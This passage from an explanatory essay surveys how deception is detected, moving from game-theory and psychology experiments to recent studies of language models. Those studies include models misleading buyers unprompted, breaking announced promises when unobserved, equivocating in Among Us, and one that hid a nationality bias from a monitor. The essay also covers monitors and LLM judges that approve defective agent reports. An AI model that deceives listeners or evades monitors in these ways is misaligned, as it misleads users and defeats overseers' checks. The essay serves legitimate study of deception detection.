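The receiver is at level 0 and knows three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep money for themselves and gain nothing from a deal unless they keep more than a threshold, 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. Against these two, the receiver can refuse low offers until the sender improves them. Against a random sender, refusing achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept any offer.

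A level 1 sender exploits this:

1. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested level −1 sender would be unlikely to make.
2. The receiver concludes that the sender is random.
3. The sender cuts its offers sharply.
4. The receiver keeps accepting. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so a long run of low ones doesn't count against the theory that the sender is random.

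The deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its threshold. The receiver's probabilities were correct for the types it knew, but they did not distinguish a mixed sequence from a suspiciously regular one.

Alon and colleagues therefore gave the receiver two further tests, which it applies to each known type after every round. The first checks whether the offers form a typical pattern for that type. The receiver simulates 200 sequences, compresses each with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and compares the results with the compressed real sequence. Repeated offers compress unusually well. The second test checks whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range it expects from that type.

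In the second test, for example, twelve random offers add up to 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. An opening offer of 0.5 followed by eleven offers of 0.1 adds up to 1.6, which is four standard deviations below that average.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it concludes that its opponent is outside its model and stops trying to predict it. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every remaining offer. This costs the receiver money too, but it makes the threat credible. Since the deceiver can simulate the receiver, it can foresee the punishment and has a reason to avoid it.

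The second game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. One player may know which of two payoff tables applies, and the other has to infer it from that player's moves. A level 1 player who knows the table can mislead a level 0 opponent with an untypical first move. A level 2 opponent recognises the trick and exploits it, and the level 1 player can't explain why it is losing. With the new mechanism, the level 1 player notices that its opponent's moves are untypical and switches to the strategy with the best guaranteed result. That strategy happens to resemble honest play, and both players end up with 0.

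In the ultimatum game, the mechanism cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, but a lower ratio doesn't always mean the receiver earned more. Against the deceiver with the lower threshold, the best settings raised the receiver's average from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round. Against the deceiver with the higher threshold, the receiver averaged more than 0.1 only when both tests were at their most lenient, because this deceiver would rather trigger the punishment than make offers that cost it money.

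False alarms were a serious problem. With the most lenient settings, the receiver wrongly punished genuinely random senders in somewhat less than half of the games, and its average earnings from them fell from 0.5 to about 0.4. With the strictest settings, it punished almost all of these senders. No single setting was best against every kind of sender.

The deceivers also adapted to the tests. They varied their offers so the sequence would not compress too well, and raised some to keep the receiver's total within the expected range. Alon and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The researchers also accept that their mechanism would miss a deceiver that perfectly imitated a known type.

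In the ultimatum game, a sender who behaves exactly like a random one has to give away half the money on average, and so gains little from the deception. The test limits the damage because the deceiver's profit comes from the same offers that the receiver is monitoring.

Sam, by contrast, gives up nothing by sounding like an honest seller, and Hana loses out only when the gearbox fails, after she has paid. A test of her earnings would detect the problem too late. It could still help if Sam were a dealer and his customers shared their results. If 10% of the cars from honest dealers broke down within a year, the chance of at least five breakdowns among twenty cars would be about 4%, so five would be a reason to investigate his business. To keep his breakdown rate typical, Sam would have to sell mostly sound cars and cheat only the occasional buyer.

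## What happens when such checks are tried on people and language models?

Experiments can test whether careful liars pass a hearer's checks about as often as honest speakers do. Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag reviewed the many psychology experiments on consistency in *The inconsistent suspect* and found little support for treating it as a sign of honesty, as lawyers and police officers often do.

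### Liars repeat, honest people reconstruct

In 2003, Granhag, Stromwall and Jonsson compared ten pairs of people who had eaten lunch together with ten pairs who had only agreed to say they had. Interviewers questioned each person twice, apart from their partner. They had only the accounts to go on, as Hana does when she looks for contradictions in what Sam tells her. Individual liars were as consistent over time as honest people, but lying pairs agreed with each other more than honest pairs did. Honest people added more new details in the second interview than liars did.

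This is because liars prepare a story and repeat it, while honest people rebuild theirs from memory, so it changes a little each time. Two honest people also have no reason to agree on details beforehand.

Vredeveldt and colleagues report that honest people were 0.5 to 2.0 times as likely as liars to be consistent in the experiments that counted consistent details. Suppose again that 20% of sellers lie. A consistent story would reduce the chance of a lie to 11% if the ratio were 2.0, but raise it to 33% if it were 0.5. Contradictions were sometimes better evidence of lying, with ratios of up to 8.4. But the high ratios came from automated interviews, or from an experiment in which people also had to describe their route backwards.

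Most of these liars were students who lied because an experimenter told them to, and they had little to lose. A real suspect may be more nervous, but also has more reason to prepare.

### Surprising the liar

Interviewers can detect lies better by asking for something a liar hasn't prepared. Aldert Vrij and colleagues questioned pairs of people about a real or invented lunch. Honest and lying pairs agreed about equally on ordinary questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, but the lying pairs contradicted each other more on unexpected ones, such as who finished eating first. In another study, liars' drawings of a restaurant matched their descriptions less well than honest people's did. However, Vredeveldt and colleagues found that surprise questions produced only small to medium differences between liars and honest people.

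Evidence the suspect doesn't know about produced larger differences. In experiments by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop. Others only moved the briefcase while looking for a film, so both groups could have left fingerprints on it. When the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start, thieves and innocent people fitted their accounts to it equally well. When the interviewer asked questions first, the thieves contradicted the evidence more often.

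Hartwig and colleagues then trained 41 police recruits to hold evidence back and compared them with 41 untrained recruits. The trained group judged 85% of suspects correctly, and the untrained group 56%. The trained recruits used evidence the way Hana uses the service record. Specific questions work better than asking suspects to tell the story, because a thief telling the story can avoid mentioning the briefcase.

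Interviewers can also reveal a single piece of evidence in stages. They might first say they have information placing the suspect in the neighbourhood, and later mention video of the suspect entering the shop. A liar who adjusts the story at each stage ends up contradicting the earlier version. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a thesis on such techniques, found that suspects' countermeasures sometimes worked and sometimes failed, but could protect one kind of consistency while weakening another. Familiarity with the event helped both liars and honest people stay consistent.

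### Fitting a lie to the hearer

In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) studied the role of plausibility in both telling and detecting lies. In their game, a sender sees the true state of the world, k, and reports a state k*, which may be false. The receiver accepts the report or challenges it. Larger lies earn the sender more if the receiver accepts them, but they are less plausible. The receiver loses by accepting a lie or challenging the truth.

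Their model of the receiver adds up, over every possible true state k, the product of three quantities:

- what the receiver would gain or lose by challenging the report if k were true;
- the probability that a sender who saw k would report k*;
- the prior probability of k.

The receiver compares this total with the value of accepting the report. The sender does a similar calculation, using the probability that the receiver will challenge each possible report. Each calculation depends on the other, so the model assumes that players think their opponents reason to various limited depths.

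People adjusted their lies to the statistics of the world, and receivers used the same statistics to choose which reports to challenge. This is evidence against the simpler theory that people dislike large lies and just add a little to the truth, because then the size of a lie shouldn't depend on what the hearer would find likely. In a second experiment, senders fitted their lies to what the audience believed, even when they knew the audience was wrong.

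The senders knew that the receiver could challenge them, and the receiver had only general knowledge of what was likely. So the receiver was checking plausibility under the conditions that suit a liar best. The experiments show that ordinary people use the hearer's beliefs much as Mouth of Truth does. But the senders gave only simple reports in a game, so the results don't show how well people judge the plausibility of a whole story.

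### Hints from a pirate

Suspicion also affects what people conceal. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) first gave 96 students scenarios in which someone had a motive to deceive, such as a gambler whose wife asks about a weekend in Las Vegas. The students chose the full truth 37% of the time, a true but misleading answer 37%, an uninformative answer 15% and a lie 10%.

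The researchers then used a game in which a pirate has to give an explorer a true hint about buried treasure. Both players see four maps, but only the pirate knows which one is genuine. A misleading hint seems to point to a false map, while an uninformative hint fits all four equally well. Some misleading hints still help the explorer, because they rule out one or two of the false maps. The more maps a misleading hint ruled out, the less often people chose it.

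In the first experiment, 120 students learned how many of the six possible senders were deceivers, from one to five. This number made no clear difference to their hints. In the second, the researchers told people directly whether the explorer expected a hint from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 people included in the analysis misled the explorer much more often when the explorer expected a teammate, and gave more uninformative hints when the explorer expected an opponent.

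The explorer was hypothetical and had no independent information. Every hint was true, so a check for false statements would have caught nobody. A hearer who shows suspicion may therefore hear fewer half-truths but more uninformative answers, leaving her less likely to form a false belief but no closer to the true one.

### Honest until it matters

When a hearer judges the source instead, a deceiver can build up a good record before lying. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested this in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* with a game of twenty periods. In each period, a sender reported whether a hidden state was 0 or 1. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1, earning more the closer it was to the truth, and then learned whether the report had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

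One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong. They had to lie about half the time but could choose when. Receivers knew both proportions but not which kind of sender they had.

The obvious trick is to tell the truth in the first four periods and lie in the fifth. Human senders did this in 27.5% of games, while standard game theory predicted about 15%. These senders earned an average of 362 points over the first five periods, compared with 297 for senders who lied earlier.

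A simple mistake would explain why this worked. Suppose a receiver thinks that every human sender lies at random half the time:

1. Before any reports, the chance that the sender is human is 80%.
2. A human who lies at random tells the truth four times in a row with probability 1/16.
3. After four true reports, the receiver compares 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05 for a human with 0.2 for a machine. The chance of a human is now only 20%.
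4. A human would lie half the time, so the receiver puts the chance of a lie in the fifth period at 10%.

But senders did not lie at random. Those who used the trick made up 22% of all senders (0.8 × 0.275), slightly more than the machines, so the real chance of a lie after four true reports was about one half.

Among 125 cases in which a receiver had seen four true reports, 59% fitted a pattern of trust that grew steadily through the fifth period. In another 24%, the receiver trusted the sender more and more but became warier in the fifth. Over the five periods, the first group averaged 627 points and the second 701. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0.5 would have earned 675.

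In another version, Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers that human senders wanted them to be wrong. This made no clear difference in the first two rounds, but the trick paid much less in the last three, so receivers apparently had to learn how to use the information. When the game ended after the fifth period, only 5% of senders used the trick, and Ettinger and Jehiel could not explain why.

Here the receiver had independent information, but it always arrived one period too late. The senders knew this and could use each confirmed truth to make the next report more believable.

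### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

For language models, researchers can give a speaker the facts and compare them with what the listener later believes. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai and colleagues call the difference belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of turns the speaker took

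Suppose Sam's car is unsound and Hana thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is sound. If one remark from Sam about servicing raises this to 0.75, her belief moves 0.15 further from the truth, and Sam's score rises by the same amount. The score would be the same if the remark were true, so the measure includes half-truths that a count of false statements would miss. It also includes honest mistakes, because it does not depend on what the speaker intended.

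Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, but at only 0.61 with the number of false statements. The model that measured misalignment knew the facts, but the listener did not and had not been told to be suspicious. An outside observer could therefore use this measure, but Hana could not.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in four kinds of conversation, such as inviting a buyer to view a house. The models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns without being told to deceive. Explicitly telling them to deceive raised deceptiveness by as much as 31%.

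The unprompted cases depended on the speaker's goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, one version of the Llama 70B model scored 0.20 as a house seller before its developer trained it to follow instructions, and 0.67 afterwards. But when it gave nutrition advice, the same training lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.33. The researchers then trained a smaller model with a penalty for misalignment. It scored 0.11 as a seller, against 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-trained version, but its average task success was also lower (0.40 against 0.53).

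### Deception for a purpose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examines nine models that announced what they would do in a game and then chose privately. The models did not have to be told to deceive, because breaking a promise could be in their own interest. The study collected 20,428 cases in which a model did not do what it had announced.

A broken promise isn't necessarily a lie, since the speaker may have meant it at the time. Another model therefore read the reasoning behind each choice and rated it from 1 to 5 for awareness of deceiving. Reasoning that never mentioned the announcement got 1, reasoning that described "reconsidering" got 3, and reasoning that noted that the others couldn't observe the choice got 5. The reasoning is more direct evidence of motive than Hana could ever have about Sam, but some companies filter it before releasing it.

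Players with a reason to deceive may not need to lie outright. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid suspicion. The models mostly equivocated, and did so more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win. Equivocal answers are hard to catch with a check that looks for contradictions.

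### What can a judge learn from the transcript?

*RAILS* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of software agents' reports on their own work. The judges saw only the text of the reports. There were 30 pairs of reports with identical wording, in which one report was about sound work and the other about defective work. None of the models approved the sound work more often than the defective work.

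The judges differed greatly in how much they relied on a report, and approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work, depending on the model. When *RAILS* required an acceptable class of evidence before approval, which served the same purpose as Hana's call to the garage, none of the judges approved defective work.

Real deceivers usually use somewhat different words from honest speakers. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models played 150 games of Werewolf in Chinese. The analysis compared 1,394 remarks by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. They also seemed more emotional, but that difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their list of emotional words.

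Five language models shown single remarks identified the speaker's side 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures how well they detect roles rather than lies, because werewolves often tell the truth and villagers can be wrong. Cui and colleagues did not check which remarks were false. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) avoids this check by defining everything a member of the mafia says as a lie. In most of the earlier studies that *WOLF* (2025) summarises, models were better at deceiving than at noticing deception.

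In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), players at an Italian science festival interrogated two copies of GPT-4.1 about an incident such as a stolen password. One copy had to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie. Each was told to persuade the player to shut down the other. Players could ask each copy up to four questions.

Players found the deceiver in 235 of 415 games (56.6%). Most asked both copies similar questions, but this made no significant difference. Asking about specific facts didn't help either. Players who did so were right 53% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't. Both copies knew the shared facts, and the player had no separate evidence to check their answers against.

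The deceptive model hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for its honest copy, and asked three times as many questions back. A simple statistical classifier that used these features and the length of the answers was right 75.6% of the time. The likelihood argument assumes that a careful liar would speak just as it does when honest, and these models did not yet do that. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of one model in three scenarios. A model can also lie without hedging, and this one had no warning that hedging would count against it.

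### Asking again

Language models can also conduct the interrogation. *PICon* (2026) describes a questioner that looks for contradictions and unverifiable claims in the answers of an agent playing an invented person. If the agent says it has a job, the questioner asks for the company, the job title, the manager's name, the office and the route to work. An agent with a well-prepared story can keep these details consistent, but a company that doesn't exist is easier to detect.

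Details were less useful in *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), a method for finding agents with hidden purposes on social networks. It estimates how likely a genuine participant, or an agent with one of various other aims, would be to give each answer, much as ViewGen used stereotypes. Leaving out the questions about checkable details lowered its accuracy score only from 0.736 to 0.729, while leaving out those about process lowered it to 0.692.

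In one test, agents claimed to be harmless. A language model acting as a judge accepted these claims, and its detection rate for hidden agents fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. The estimating method instead rated these agents as more suspicious, because genuine participants don't usually claim to be harmless without a reason.

Another approach is to ask the same thing in different ways. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) pairs a simple question with a related, more complex one. If a model gets the simple question right but contradicts that answer in the complex one, it may be saying something it considers false. A model that is mistaken should get both wrong. The paper acknowledges that a model may also fail the complex question because it is too hard, so the test can't show why a model contradicted itself. It would also miss a deceiver that gave the same false answer to both questions.

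### Is the offer too good to be true?

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can break any promise. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, looked for lies by calculating what each player would gain from a proposal. They used CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level and can estimate how well a player will do after any set of moves. For each proposal, they calculated three values:

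- Bait is how much the hearer would gain by following the proposal if the speaker kept the promise.
- Switch is how much the hearer would lose if the speaker then broke it.
- Edge is how much the speaker would gain if the hearer followed the proposal while the speaker carried out a different plan.

A classifier combined these values with the wording of the message. This resembles the search for an ulterior motive, except that it doesn't require a contradiction first. The classifier was tested on 1,000 messages from human players, who had marked 80 of them as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. A small Llama model that was given the message, the board and CICERO's predicted moves flagged 44 of the lies, but also 412 honest messages. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, hardly better than the 8% expected from choosing at random.

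The classifier missed 61 lies. In 41 of them, including false excuses and professions of loyalty, it found no proposal to evaluate. It made one false accusation, against a player who would have gained from a betrayal but kept the promise. An honest seller who wants to sell his car is in the same position. The liars here were people pursuing their own goals, and they didn't know the program would examine their messages. A deceiver with a similar program could choose proposals that looked less tempting, though these might also be less profitable.

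The table compares the conditions under which the detectors worked.

| Study | Closest early check | Did the deceiver know of it? | Independent information | Source of the deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAILS* | None, since the words are identical | No strategy involved | None until the protocol requires evidence | Built into the test |
| Cui and colleagues | Judging the wording | Knew that other players were suspicious, not how judges would score the words | Labelled examples from other games | Assigned role |
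| Candussio and colleagues | Contradiction, for players; wording, for the classifier | Knew of the interrogation, not of the classifier | None beyond shared facts | Permission to deceive |
| *Moderation by Interrogation* | Stereotypes of speakers | Claimed innocence in one test | A model of how different speakers answer | Hidden purpose |
| *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* | Contradiction | No | The correct answers | No instruction to deceive |
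| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Ulterior motive | No | The board and CICERO's estimates | The speaker's own goals |

### Can a language model believe or intend anything?

Because language models have no readable store of beliefs and goals, researchers have to infer them. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed definitions of belief and intention that depend only on behaviour, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies them. Roughly, a system believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. The system intends an outcome if that outcome was its reason for acting as it did. To test for intention, we ask whether the system would still prefer the same action if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

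The paper's example is a war game. S is usually strong but occasionally weak, and T can't tell which. S always defends its position, even when weak, and T attacks only if S retreats. If T was never going to attack, S would be content to defend when strong and retreat when weak, which would reveal its strength. S therefore defends when weak to prevent an attack, by making T think S is strong. We could likewise ask whether Sam would still praise the gearbox if Hana had already decided to buy the car.

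Hana can't repeat the sale to find out, but researchers can run a language model again with a different prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) recommend such experiments in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* and explain why the results may still be hard to interpret. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may be deliberately misleading its owner, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining even when the owner is clearly sceptical, a learned habit is the better explanation.

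One of their examples is a model that summarised loan applications for a second model to judge. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It might have been planning to hide its bias from the monitor, or just following a habit that training had reinforced. The result of the behavioural test depends on when we apply it. If the monitor had been different during training, the model might have learned to write differently, but once trained, it might keep its habit even without a monitor.

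Smith and colleagues also ask whether a model that follows an instruction to play a liar is really trying to deceive anyone. This question affects the results from RogueAI and Werewolf more than those from the house sale, where the models were told only to persuade. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts an answer it gave in another conversation may be sincere both times.

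A more basic objection is that a language model produces plausible text without any view of whether it is true. If so, its false statements would be bullshit in Sakama and colleagues' sense, not lies, and a hearer would have no hidden contrary belief to find.

This objection concerns particular statements, so researchers can test it case by case. Suppose a model playing the seller tells a buyer that the house has a garage. Researchers can ask another copy of the model, with the same facts but nothing to sell, whether there is one. If the copy reliably says no, and the seller says yes only when this helps to attract the buyer, it is hard to argue that the model has no view about the garage. If the copy's answers vary at random, the objection is convincing. *Did you lie?* (2026) tries to establish what models believe before testing lie detectors, by using models whose beliefs the researchers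 have verified. For one detector, the model is asked whether it has just lied, and its internal activity is examined as it answers yes or no. A buyer who sees only the transcript has no access to that activity.
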